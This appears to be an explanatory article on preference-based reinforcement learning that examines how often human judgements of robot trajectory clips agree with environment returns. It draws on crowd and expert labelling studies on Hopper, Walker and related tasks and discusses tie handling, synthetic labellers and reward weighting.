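# Do human judgements of trajectories agree with environment returns? Evidence from continuous control and its use in testing learned rewards

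## What is compared when human judgements are set against returns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and it learns to collect as much reward as possible. For simulated robots, a designer usually writes the reward as a formula over quantities the simulator can measure, such as speed or height. Alternatively, people watch pairs of short clips of the agent and say which is better, and a neural network learns a reward function from their choices. This approach is called preference-based reinforcement learning or, more broadly, reinforcement learning from human feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to two papers from 2011.

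Researchers often test learning from human choices on tasks that already have a reward formula. They hide the formula from the agent, let it learn from the choices alone, and then use the formula to score the result. This makes sense only to the extent that people choose the behaviour that the formula scores highly. Whether they do is an empirical question, and it is easily confused because several different comparisons go by the same name.

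### One task and its return

The Hopper, a standard test task, is a simulated robot in two dimensions with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a single foot. Its goal is to hop to the right. According to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* documentation (the foundation maintains Gymnasium, a library of such tasks), the agent acts once every 0.008 seconds. It reads eleven numbers that describe the state of the body, among them the height of the torso, the joint angles and the velocities, and it sends three torques, each between −1 and 1, to the joints. The rule that turns states into actions is the agent's policy. At each step the environment pays out

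reward = 1 (while the hopper is "healthy") + forward speed in metres per second − 0.001 × (sum of the squared torques).

By default, "healthy" mainly means that the torso is higher than 0.7 metres and leans less than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) in either direction. The episode ends if the hopper becomes unhealthy, usually because it has fallen. Otherwise the episode lasts 1,000 steps, or eight seconds.

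A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode, and a segment is any unbroken stretch of it. The return of a trajectory is its accumulated reward, R = Σ γʰ r(s_h, a_h), where s_h and a_h are the state and action at step h and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. With γ = 1, the return is a plain sum. In the Hopper environment, a hopper that stands still for the whole episode then collects about 1,000, and one that travels at 2 metres per second throughout collects nearly 3,000, since the torque penalty totals at most 3. A hopper that moves equally fast but falls after 300 steps covers 4.8 metres and collects only about 900, less than the one that stands still. Somebody who had asked for a robot that hops forward might well rank the hopper that fell above the one that stood still.

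### Learning a reward from choices

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method the form that much later work follows. Three processes run in parallel. The first runs the policy and trains it on the current reward estimate. The second selects pairs of segments from the resulting trajectories and shows them to a person as clips of one to two seconds. The third trains a neural network, which estimates the reward, to fit all the choices so far. The person can pick either clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell". Pairs marked "can't tell" are left out of the data.

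What connects a choice to a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write S(A) for the learned reward summed over clip A. The model sets

P(A preferred to B) = exp S(A) / (exp S(A) + exp S(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(S(B) − S(A))).

Chess ratings work in the same manner: the gap between two players' Elo points gives the probability that one beats the other. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for each pair is

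loss = −[μ(A) ln P(A preferred to B) + μ(B) ln P(B preferred to A)],

where μ puts all its weight on the chosen clip, or one half on each for a tie.

Suppose the network gives clip A a sum of 2 and clip B a sum of 1. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. If the person chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the person chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and the next adjustment moves the two sums closer together. Enough such answers reverse their order. If the person calls it a tie, the loss is 0.81, and it would be lowest if the sums were equal.

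The formula uses only the difference between the sums, so adding a constant to the reward of every step changes no prediction when both clips are equally long. In the Hopper, choices between equally long clips of upright hoppers therefore carry no information about the bonus of 1 per step for staying healthy, the term that put the motionless hopper ahead of the one that fell. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem, though for another reason. They held that ending an episode at a fall reveals something about the task, so they replaced such endings with a penalty, which made all episodes the same length.

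The plain model also implies that a person's error rate approaches zero as the gap between the clips grows. But people sometimes press the wrong key even on easy pairs, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the answer is random. Under that assumption, the predicted probability of either answer cannot exceed 95%, and the loss from one contrary answer is at most −ln 0.05, about 3, whereas the unadjusted loss has no upper limit. The adjusted model still assumes that people judge a clip by its summed reward, called its partial return. In a rival account, they judge it by regret, which is how far the decisions in the clip fall short of the best ones available.

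### When a return can grade a learned reward

According to the 2017 paper, an environment's reward function r can serve as a test if a person's preferences are "generated by" r, meaning that the person prefers segment A to segment B whenever r summed over A exceeds r summed over B. An agent that has learned what the person wants should then collect a high total under r, so anyone who knows r can measure the agent's success as a number. The usual procedure, which Kaufmann and colleagues call the rollout method, is to train a policy on the learned reward, run it, and estimate its value under the known reward.

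A low return alone doesn't show whether an agent failed to learn what a person wanted. Suppose an agent trained on a person's choices earns 40% of the return of an agent trained directly on the environment's reward formula. If the formula generates the person's preferences, something went wrong in the learning. If not, the agent may have learned exactly what the person wanted, and the low return may reflect a difference between the person's preferences and the formula.

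Read strictly, the definition allows no errors, so a single contrary choice refutes it. The Bradley–Terry model offers a workable version, in which a person chooses the clip with the larger sum of rewards more than half the time. A person who followed this model exactly, using the environment's reward, would contradict the return on 27% of pairs whose returns differ by 1 and on nearly half of pairs whose returns differ by 0.1. Disagreement with the return therefore does not prove that a person values something other than the environment's reward.

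Before using the standard reward formulas for grading, Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty on large torques from their tasks. Viewers cannot see torques, and the paper concludes that rewards with this penalty "are not good representatives of human preferences over trajectories". The penalty is tiny on the Hopper, but removing it matters in principle because it brought the formula closer to what people could judge.

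### Labels without people

Most research in this area involves no people during training. Instead, a program called a synthetic labeller, oracle or scripted teacher compares the summed environment reward of two segments and marks the larger one as preferred. Christiano and colleagues used one alongside human contractors, who needed three to five seconds for an average query and between 30 minutes and five hours for an experiment. A program answers immediately and for free. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues also attribute the prevalence of synthetic feedback to the cost and complexity of user studies. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) add that nobody has access to the reward function in a person's head, so an experiment with real people lacks an exact target to measure against.

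With a synthetic labeller, the "generated by" condition holds by construction, because the same formula produces both the labels and the agent's score. Such an experiment can show whether an algorithm recovers a reward from comparisons, but it provides no evidence about human judgements.

*B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based learning, tries to narrow that gap by adding human failings to its simulated teacher. The teacher first discards a pair if both segments are too poor to compare, then declares a tie if their summed rewards are too close. Otherwise, it draws a choice from a Bradley–Terry formula with two extra settings. β multiplies the summed rewards, and γ discounts the earlier steps of each segment. A very large β makes the choice deterministic, and β = 0 makes both segments equally likely to be chosen. Finally, the teacher may flip its answer by mistake. Lee and colleagues switch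 these failings on one at a time.

| Teacher | Human habit it imitates | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none | always marks the segment with the larger sum |
| Stoc | inconsistency | draws the choice at random with β = 1 |
| Mistake | slips | flips the oracle's answer with probability 0.1 |
| Skip | passing over two bad clips | gives no label if both sums fall below a threshold |
| Equal | calling a near-draw a tie | gives each segment one half if the sums differ by less than a threshold |
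| Myopic | remembering the end of a clip best | multiplies the reward k steps before the end by 0.9ᵏ |

Under the Myopic rule, a step ten places before the end counts about a third as much as the last step. Because reward scales differ between tasks, *B-Pref* ties the thresholds for Skip and Equal to the agent's current performance. *RIME* (2024), a paper on learning from noisy preferences, restates the threshold for ties as 0.1 times the current policy's average return, scaled down to the length of the segment. If a policy has an average return of 2,000 over 1,000 steps, an average 50-step segment has a return of 100, and the Equal teacher calls a tie whenever the returns of two 50-step segments differ by less than 10.

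Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two walking and two manipulation tasks. They reported the success rate for manipulation and the normalised return for walking, which is the agent's average return divided by that of an agent trained on the true reward. Both algorithms performed fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc, the two that give wrong labels. On the harder walking task, ties and skipped pairs even helped more than a full set of perfect labels.

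All six of these teachers start from the environment reward and then lose or distort some of it. None of them represents a person who cares about a smooth gait, which the reward formula does not value, so robustness to a 10% error rate is little evidence of how an algorithm would perform with such a person. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that each flaw alone may not model real behaviour exactly. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) extends the approach by scripting several users with differing preferences, but it still follows the *B-Pref* scheme in adding noise, which changes 16% or 28% of their labels.

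### Labels, rankings and trained agents

When a paper reports that human judgements match the return, it may mean any of three things.

The most direct comparison is between the label a person gives a pair of trajectories and the label implied by their returns. The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which the two labels match, and it depends on how ties are treated. If a person prefers the higher-return trajectory in 70 of 100 pairs, prefers the lower-return one in 15, and calls the other 15 ties although their returns differ, the rate is 70% with ties counted as disagreements and 82% with ties excluded. The rate also depends on which pairs the experimenter picked, because everyone finds close pairs hard to judge.

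Comparing rankings tests whether human judgements and returns put whole trajectories or policies in the same order, often with a rank correlation such as the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. Errors on single pairs can cancel out in a ranking. If a person picks the clip from the better of two policies only 60% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority over 101 such pairs favours the better policy with a probability of about 98%. Agreement on clips can also disappear over whole episodes. In clips of the motionless hopper and the one that fell, taken while both were upright, the moving hopper earns 3 per step and the motionless one earns 1, so the preferences of a person who wants forward motion match the returns on every pair. Over the whole episodes, the motionless hopper has the higher return, 1,000 against 900, but the person may still prefer the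 one that moved.

Finally, one can train agents on the labels and compare how they perform. An agent's behaviour depends on thousands of labels and on how the network generalises from them, so a mismatch in labels need not change performance. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared labels from a crowd with synthetic ones on three simulated tasks (stand, walk and run) and found that policies could perform similarly without strong agreement between the labels. On Ant, a task with a walking robot, the human labels of Christiano and colleagues even led to a higher return than synthetic labels, which match the return on every pair by definition, though this was a single run. Neither the performance of trained agents nor a measured agreement rate can therefore substitute for the other.

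### Which is the yardstick?

If a person prefers clip A but clip B has the higher return, either the preference or the return has to be taken as the standard, and the other counted as wrong. There is a reasonable case for each choice.

The return is exact, repeatable and takes no effort to compute. It covers the entire episode, including quantities that no video shows. The person has seen only a second or two of video and answered within a few seconds. Different people also label differently, which Kaufmann and colleagues list among the difficulties of collecting feedback. If the person and the designer of the reward want the same thing, it is reasonable to treat a disagreement between the judgement and the return as the person's mistake.

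However, the reward formula is only a stand-in for what its designers wanted. To get a robot that hops, they rewarded speed and staying upright, with a small penalty for effort, because a simulator can compute these. Kaufmann and colleagues describe how such formulas end up rewarding behaviour that only tends to accompany the goal, and how agents then exploit the difference. Moreover, the tasks for which learning from people would be most useful have no formula to compare judgements with. Christiano and colleagues taught the Hopper to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour, and could grade the result only by watching it.

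The case for the human judgement is weaker, however, when the judges work from instructions. The contractors in the 2017 study were told that a hopper's first priority is to move to the right and that, if two clips are roughly tied, they should judge by the height of its centre. These instructions are very nearly the reward formula in words. High agreement under them shows that people can apply a stated criterion to video, but not what they would have chosen without instructions.

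A person may disagree with the return because they made a mistake or because they count different things as good than the reward function does. A single label cannot show which, but labels from several people can help. If people err independently on one pair in ten, the chance that five of them all choose the clip with the lower return by mistake is one in 100,000, so carelessness is a poor explanation when all five do. A misleading camera angle could still have fooled them all, and to rule that out, researchers would have to change what people see or ask for their reasons.

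## Studies in which people and the return judge the same pairs

Metcalf and colleagues (2024) compared crowd labels with synthetic ones. Fifty people judged every pair, so their answers show how often people choose the trajectory with the higher return and how much they agree with one another. The researchers then trained agents on both sets of labels.

### A crowd judges the Walker

The robot was the Walker, a simulated torso on two legs that moves in two dimensions. It belongs to the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of test tasks, and has three tasks: stand, walk and run. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, write out the reward for walking. At each step it is

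reward = posture × (5 × speed score + 1) / 6.

The posture score approaches 1 when the torso is upright and at least 1.2 metres high. The speed score equals the forward speed in metres per second, up to a maximum of 1. A walker that stands upright without moving therefore earns one sixth of the maximum reward. The running reward has the same form, but its speed score reaches 1 only at 8 metres per second.

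Each agent began with 1,000 random steps and 9,000 steps of exploration without any reward for the task. The researchers then picked 200 pairs of clips from its behaviour and sent them to the crowd. They repeated this every 20,000 steps until step 190,000, for a total of ten rounds. Participants read a description of the task, which for walking was the one Christiano and colleagues had used, and then chose the better example, called a tie or answered "cannot tell". The 2,033 participants came from 46 countries and gave an average of 138 answers each, and nobody judged the same pair twice. The majority answer became the pair's label.

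Since no agent had yet learned anything about its task, the first 200 pairs were the same for all three. The crowd judged each pair three times, once each for standing, walking and running. The researchers removed 27 pairs on which a majority answered "cannot tell". On the remaining 173 pairs, the crowd's label matched the synthetic one 71% of the time for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running.

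Some of the mismatches are ties, because in this round the crowd recorded ties and the synthetic labeller never did. Metcalf and colleagues do not report the share of ties but found it similar across the three tasks, so it can hardly exceed 25%, the total share of mismatches on walking. On running, 42% of the labels failed to match, so the crowd must have chosen the lower-return clip on at least about 17% of the pairs. Ties therefore cannot account for the whole gap between running and the other two tasks.

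The running reward may explain part of it. None of these early walkers can run, and most flail. If one speeds up from 0 to 0.4 metres per second with the same posture, its walking reward triples, but its running reward rises by only a quarter. Among flailing walkers, the running return therefore depends mostly on posture, while people asked about running may look for movement. The paper doesn't break the matches down by posture or speed, so this is a conjecture.

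The majority vote of fifty participants can also match the return more often than individual participants do. Suppose 28 people choose clip A, 15 choose clip B and 7 call a tie, and A has the higher return. The pair counts as a full match, although a participant picked at random would have had a 56% chance of matching the return. The 71% for standing is the majority's rate, and the rate for an individual may be lower.

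### Agreement among the fifty

Metcalf and colleagues measured how far participants agreed with one another using Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

P is the probability that two participants who judged the same pair of clips gave the same answer, averaged over all pairs of clips. Pₑ is what this probability would be if everyone had answered at random, with each answer given as often overall as it actually was. κ is 1 if everyone agrees and about 0 if people agree no more often than they would by chance.

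κ was about 0.1 in the first round and 0.45 in the last. If, for example, 40% of all answers favoured the first clip, 40% favoured the second, 15% were ties and 5% were "cannot tell", Pₑ would be 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.345. Two participants would then give the same answer 41% of the time with a κ of 0.1, and 64% of the time with a κ of 0.45.

People's agreement with the return fell sharply in the second round for standing and running, and a little for walking. In the last two rounds, it fell for walking but rose slightly for the other tasks. Over all ten rounds, agreement was highest for walking, followed by running and then standing, which had ranked second in the first round.

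On the standing task, the crowd increasingly preferred one clip to the other as training went on, and by the eighth round participants largely agreed on most pairs. Yet over the whole study, the crowd matched the return less on this task than on any other. With so many judges, independent mistakes are unlikely to be the cause, which suggests that participants shared a criterion other than the return or misread the videos in the same way.

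Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people find it harder to guide an agent once its behaviour comes close to the target. Their data support this only in part. Matching fell on walking, which fits their conclusion, but κ rose, which led them to suggest elsewhere in the paper that choosing became easier during training, perhaps because more pairs contained one clearly better example. Both may be true of different pairs, since a late round can mix obvious choices with very close ones. κ is also hard to compare across rounds because every round used new clips.

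The researchers tested whether pairs on which participants agreed produce better agents, as would be expected if disagreement were mostly noise. Using pairs from the first round, they trained one reward on the 100 with the most agreement, another on the 100 with the least, and others on 100 random pairs, then scored the resulting agents by normalised return. On walking, the agents scored 0.56 with the most agreed-upon pairs, 0.49 with the least agreed-upon and 0.87 with random ones. On standing, the scores were 0.55, 0.44 and 0.66. High agreement beat random selection only on running, by 1.08 to 1.01, and this difference was within a standard deviation. Random pairs may have done better on the other tasks because people agree most on pairs with an obvious winner, and a reward network trained only on these learns little about finer differences.

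### Agents trained on the crowd's labels

The two sets of labels from the first round can also be compared directly, because they cover the same clips. The researchers fitted a reward to each set and trained agents on it for 20,000 steps. They also ran the full procedure, with all ten rounds of labels, for 500,000 steps.

| Task | Labels matching in round 1 | Normalised return after round 1, human / synthetic | Steps 0–190,000, human / synthetic | Steps 190,000–500,000, human / synthetic |
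|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.71 | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.75 | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Run | 0.58 | 1.01 / 0.96 | 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

After the first round, human labels led to higher returns than synthetic ones on all three tasks, even though the synthetic labels matched the return on every pair. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to ties. The synthetic labeller records a full preference however small the difference in return, but a tie is more accurate when the returns are nearly equal. So a label that counts as a mismatch can still give the network accurate information about the return.

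Running had the lowest agreement but also the smallest gap between the two kinds of agent. The researchers infer that labels need not match for agents to perform alike. But normalised return divides by the return of the agent trained on the environment reward, and that agent learns running more slowly than standing or walking. It had probably not learned much after so few steps either, which would make a ratio near 1 easy to reach. Many of the mismatches may also have been on pairs with almost equal returns, where choosing the wrong clip does little harm. The study tested neither explanation. The result for running shows that agents can perform similarly early in training when only 58% of labels agree, but it is weak evidence that the two kinds of label are interchangeable.

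In the full procedure, the agents scored almost the same until the last round of labels, after which their scores diverged. The gap was largest on standing, where the agents trained on human labels stayed at about 0.6 while those trained on synthetic labels reached 0.96. This gap cannot be attributed to the labels alone. Each round of labels changes how an agent behaves, and its behaviour supplies the clips for the next round, so from the second round on the crowd and the synthetic labeller were judging different clips. There were also no new labels after step 190,000, so each agent trained for another 310,000 steps on a reward that was no longer being corrected. The matching rates do not have this problem, because the researchers computed a synthetic label for every pair that the crowd had judged.

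### Experts judge recorded trajectories

In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained agents offline, using only previously recorded trajectories, so the trajectories were the same whoever labelled them. Their tasks included the Hopper, the similar two-legged Walker2d, and AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. They also used a robot arm that lifts a cube or puts a can into a bin.

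The researchers labelled the pairs themselves instead of crowdsourcing because they expected a crowd's labels to be noisy. They judged between 100 and 1,000 randomly drawn pairs per dataset and could give a neutral answer. Each clip covered 100 steps and lasted three seconds. On the Hopper, 100 steps are only 0.8 seconds of simulated time, so the labellers watched it in slow motion. According to the paper, most datasets took ten minutes or less to label, including some with 500 pairs. For those, that is at most 1.2 seconds per pair, less than half the length of a clip, so either the labellers often decided before the clips ended or the figure is wrong.

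Their instructions deliberately departed from the environment reward. For the Hopper, the aim was to get as far right as possible with little energy, but labellers were to mark down a clip with an unsteady landing even if the robot had travelled further in it. For Walker2d, they were to mark down a robot that was about to fall or that walked abnormally, for instance on one leg. The environment rewards contain no term for an unsteady landing or an odd gait. In *S-EPOA* (2024), the researchers also labelled clips themselves, but their instructions for a simulated cheetah running were to prefer the faster clip. A labeller following the Hopper instructions will contradict the return more often than one following the cheetah instructions, even if both have the same tastes.

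Kim and colleagues compared their own labels with those of an error-free scripted teacher. They chart the agreement for each task and describe the disagreement as "quite high" across all tasks. It is hard to tell how much the labellers would have disagreed with the teacher without the instructions. The instructions are arguably evidence too, because people who knew the tasks well wrote down what they wanted from a robot, and it was not quite what the formula rewards.

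The clearest examples come from AntMaze. In one pair, the researchers thought the scripted teacher chose wrongly because it did not account for the direction in which the ant was moving. If one ant is close to the goal but walking away from it, and another is further off but heading towards it, a teacher that counts only closeness over a three-second clip will pick the first, while a person who can see where each is going will pick the second. In another pair, the scripted teacher preferred the ant nearer the goal even though that ant had flipped onto its back, and the human labeller chose the other.

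These examples are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the AntMaze reward as sparse, which means that the robot receives a reward only within a set distance of the goal. Under such a reward, two ants outside that distance have equal returns, even if one is closer to the goal. Yet the paper explains that the scripted teacher chose the flipped ant because it was closer, which would require a reward that increases as the ant nears the goal. If the labels did come from the sparse reward, many of them would be arbitrary. For example, the ideal teacher that Lee and colleagues define picks the second clip whenever the first does not have the larger sum of rewards, so it would pick the second clip in every pair with zero reward on both sides. Some of the measured disagreement on AntMaze could then reflect how the program breaks ties.

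### A gap that depends on the learner

Kim and colleagues had a further reason to doubt scripted teachers: two existing types of reward model did worse when they learned from people. The first is the usual one, which computes the reward for a step from that step alone. The second uses a network with memory, so that earlier steps can influence the reward for later ones. Both add up the rewards within a clip with equal weight. The researchers' own model, the Preference Transformer, also takes earlier steps into account, but it replaces the plain sum in the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted one:

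S(A) = Σ w_t r_t.

Here r_t is the reward for step t, computed from all the steps up to t, and w_t is the importance of that step, computed from the whole clip. In AntMaze, the weights rose when, for example, the ant turned towards the goal or flipped onto its back. If all the weights equal 1 and each reward depends only on the current step, the model reduces to the usual one.

The following scores put a random agent at 0 and an expert at 100 by environment return. Each is an average over two datasets.

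| Reward model | Hopper, scripted labels | Hopper, human labels | Walker2d, scripted labels | Walker2d, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual model | 71 | 35 | 88 | 90 |
| Model with memory | 79 | 48 | 92 | 94 |
| Preference Transformer | 67 | 77 | 94 | 91 |

The two older models did worse overall with human labels on these tasks only because of their Hopper results. On Walker2d they did slightly better with human labels. The Hopper results also varied widely. On one Hopper dataset, the usual model with human labels averaged 12 over eight runs, with a standard deviation of 30.

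Kim and colleagues take the gap as a sign that scripted teachers do not model people exactly and can mislead. They may be right, but the gap is limited evidence about the quality of the human labels. The Preference Transformer, in the last row of the table, was trained on the same human labels and scored 77 on the Hopper, higher than it scored with scripted labels. The human labels evidently contained enough information to reach a high return, but the older models did not use it.

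*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reuses the labels from 2023 with a different method. Human labels gave slightly better results than scripted ones on the Hopper (109 against 106) but worse results on Walker2d (59 against 66 on one dataset and 91 against 108 on the other). The two older models showed the opposite pattern with the same human labels, so the gap cannot come from the labels alone.

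Several papers also rely on the same small set of labels, which covers 1,200 pairs in all for the Hopper and Walker2d. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) uses them too, but had to collect new labels for the HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, because it found no public ones. When results based on the shared labels agree across papers, they may simply reflect the habits of one group of labellers.

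Kim and colleagues also compared trajectories from AntMaze agents trained on the different reward models, without knowing which model each agent had been trained on. They judged 40 sets of pairs, skipping those in which both agents had failed equally. They preferred the agents trained on the Preference Transformer to those trained on either older model, and these agents also had the highest average return on AntMaze. Human judgement and return therefore agreed on this ranking of a few agents, although the same researchers had found that they disagreed on single clips.

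### When labellers can see the return

Cao and colleagues (2025) asked five volunteers to label pairs of 50-step clips of a robot arm opening a window, with a budget of 400 pairs. They write that in comparisons of a certain kind "most labellers in fact preferred the segment with the lower cumulative return". This might seem to be the strongest evidence of disagreement so far. Their explanation is that a clip can score well under the environment reward and still look clumsy or indirect.

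The remark accompanies a single illustrated comparison and includes no agreement rate. "Most" could mean three of the five volunteers. The remark does not imply that the volunteers chose the lower-return clip on most of the pairs they saw.

The design would also have distorted any estimate of how often people agree with the return. The interface displayed each clip's return above it, as a reference for doubtful cases, and the instructions asked volunteers to avoid ties. A volunteer who could not decide could easily choose the clip with the higher return, which would count as agreement. A choice against the displayed return is stronger evidence of disagreement than one made without seeing it, because the volunteer knowingly overruled the return. Cao and colleagues show that volunteers did this, but their study cannot be used to estimate how often.

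### The rates side by side

*Uni-RLHF* (2024) introduced a platform for collecting human feedback and used crowd workers to label clips from several standard tasks. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026), a study of robots that plan with learned rewards, compared 2,000 of these labels per task with the ranking by return. It found 73% agreement on HalfCheetah and 64% on Hopper, with ties on 10–15% of the pairs.

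Bakshi and Bose also labelled clips of a robot arm themselves, in two tasks: opening a drawer and sliding a plate. They watched two clips side by side, in random order and without knowing the returns, and could answer "can't tell". When they decided, they agreed with the return on more than 97% of pairs. They both labelled the same 100 drawer pairs, both reached a decision on 73 of these, and made the same choice on all 73.

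The two published agreement rates treat ties differently. The rate for the blind labels covers only decided pairs. For the crowd labels, Bakshi and Bose report a share "of pairs", which suggests that they count ties as disagreements. The table gives the rate both ways where the share of ties is known. An asterisk marks a rate converted from the published one, and for the crowd labels the conversion assumes that the published rate counts ties as disagreements.

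| Labels and task | Who labelled | Clip length | Ties | Agreement, ties as disagreements | Agreement, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues, stand, round 1 | crowd, majority of 50 | not stated | allowed, share not stated | 71% | not stated |
| Same, walk | crowd, majority of 50 | not stated | allowed, share not stated | 75% | not stated |
| Same, run | crowd, majority of 50 | not stated | allowed, share not stated | 58% | not stated |
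| Kim and colleagues, all tasks | the researchers | 100 steps (3 seconds) | neutral answer allowed | charted only; disagreement "quite high" | not stated |
| *Uni-RLHF*, HalfCheetah | crowd | 200 steps | 10–15% | 73% | 81–86%* |
| *Uni-RLHF*, Hopper | crowd | 200 steps | 10–15% | 64% | 71–75%* |
| Bakshi and Bose, drawer | first researcher, blind | 50 steps | 18% | 80%* | 97.6% |
| Same, drawer | second researcher, blind | 50 steps | 13% | 85%* | 97.7% |
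| Same, plate | one researcher, blind | 50 steps | 17% | 81%* | 97.2% |

### How ties move a rate

The first researcher's drawer labels show how much the agreement rate depends on whether undecided pairs are counted. This person could not decide on 55 of the 300 pairs. Of the remaining 245 choices, about 239 matched the return and 6 went against it. Agreement is 97.6% if only decided pairs are counted (239/245), which measures how reliable a choice is once the person has made it. It falls to 80% if all pairs are counted (239/300), which is the chance that a pair will yield a label matching the return.

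Leaving out ties raises the measured agreement, because people mostly call ties on close pairs, which are also the ones they would be most likely to get wrong. Suppose the differences in return across a set of pairs follow a bell curve, and a person perceives each difference with a random error whose standard deviation is three quarters that of the differences. If this person has to choose every time, the choice matches the return on 80% of pairs. If the same person, with no change in perception or values, may call a tie whenever the perceived difference is small, and does so on 18% of pairs, agreement on the rest is 85%. If they call a tie on 70% of pairs, it is 97%.

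Bakshi and Bose each compared 100 pairs of plans that their robot was considering, and both called about 70% of them ties. They warn that this inflates the agreement on the remaining pairs. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without the share of ties, and comparing two studies can be misleading if one allowed ties and the other discouraged them.

However, ties do not explain all the differences in the table. In their blind labels, the two researchers chose the clip with the lower return on about 2% of all pairs, a measure that avoids the problem of ties. If the crowd rates do count ties as disagreements, the crowd chose the lower-return clip on 12–17% of all pairs for the HalfCheetah and 21–26% for the Hopper, several times as often as the researchers.

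The researchers' expertise may explain their higher agreement with the return, but so may their clips and task. Their drawer clips came from an arm that copied a competent demonstration, with anywhere from no random noise to a great deal added to its movements. Many pairs must have compared a capable arm with a badly disturbed one, and the spread of quality among the clips affects any agreement rate. A drawer also visibly opens or stays shut, while the return of a hopping robot depends on its speed and on whether it stays up. None of these studies had crowd workers and experts label the same clips under the same instructions, which would be needed to separate these influences.

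## What people judge by and what the return adds up

A viewer who wants a robot to move forward and stay upright wants roughly what the Hopper's reward formula measures, but may still choose the clip with the lower return. The return is a sum of points, with each aim scored at a fixed rate. The viewer may instead rank the aims by importance, miss one that the video does not show, or choose by where the robot seems to be heading.

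### Speed, survival and effort

The Hopper's reward has the same parts as those of the HalfCheetah and the Ant, a four-legged robot that moves in three dimensions:

reward per step = survival bonus + forward speed − c × (sum of the squared torques).

The table gives Gymnasium's default constants. Each torque lies between −1 and 1, so the torque cost is at most c times the number of motors. If the torques are random, the cost averages a third of that maximum.

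| Robot | Survival bonus | c | Motors | Highest torque cost per step | Average cost of random torques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | 0.001 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| HalfCheetah | none | 0.1 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Ant (which also has a small penalty for contact forces) | 1 | 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 1.33 |

These constants set how much each aim counts relative to the others. On the Hopper, staying up for one step is worth as much as moving at 1 metre per second for one step. The motionless hopper therefore scores about 1,000, while the one that moved at 2 metres per second and fell after 300 steps scores about 900. If the designer had set the bonus for staying up at 0.5, the one that fell would be ahead, by 750 to 500. A viewer told to value forward motion will probably prefer the moving hopper either way, so whether this viewer agrees with the return depends on the size of a bonus the viewer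 doesn't know about.

The HalfCheetah has no survival bonus, and its episodes do not end when it falls. A cheetah that slides forward on its back earns as much as one that runs at the same speed with the same torques. The HalfCheetah's formula is the closest of the three to the instructions that Christiano and colleagues gave their labellers, which were to prefer the cheetah that moves to the right as fast as possible. Having only one visible aim may partly explain why crowd labels matched the return more often on the HalfCheetah than on the Hopper.

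The invisible torque penalty, which Christiano and colleagues removed, hardly matters on the Hopper, but on the Ant it can outweigh the rest of the reward. If an ant walks at 1 metre per second with an average squared torque of 0.5 in each of its eight motors, it earns 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 per step, while an ant standing still with its motors off earns 1. Without the penalty, the walking ant earns 2 and the motionless one still earns 1. An ant that thrashes at random without getting anywhere loses a third of a point per step with the penalty, so its return is higher the sooner its episode ends.

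Viewers can sometimes guess effort from how violently a robot moves, and Kim and colleagues asked for hoppers that use little energy. But two robots can look equally still while one rests and the other applies torque to hold itself up. If the return includes a torque penalty, some of its disagreement with judgements from video will remain however careful the labellers are.

### Priorities instead of weights

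In a weighted sum, enough of one thing can always make up for a lack of another. The instructions from 2017 often rule this out. For the Ant, labellers were to judge first by whether it was upright, and to compare speed only if both ants were upright or neither was. Under the default formula, an ant receives a survival bonus whenever its torso is between 0.2 and 1 metre above the ground, so even an ant lying on its back can receive it. If that ant slides at 1 metre per second, it earns 2 per step before torque penalties, while an upright ant that stands still earns 1. A labeller who follows the instructions must choose the upright one. Christiano and colleagues think human labels outperformed synthetic ones on the Ant because of this emphasis on standing.

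The rule for the Hopper, with distance first and height as the tiebreaker, cannot be written as a sum of rewards at all. Suppose a labeller treats distances within 0.3 metres of each other as roughly tied and sees three clips:

| Clip | Distance moved | Height of the centre |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 metres | 0.3 metres |
| B | 1.8 metres | 0.4 metres |
| C | 1.6 metres | 0.5 metres |

B beats A and C beats B on height, but A beats C on distance because the gap between them is 0.4 metres. No reward function can reproduce this cycle, since B would need a larger sum than A, C a larger sum than B, and A a larger sum than C. A person who applies the instructions perfectly will therefore disagree with any return on at least one of these pairs.

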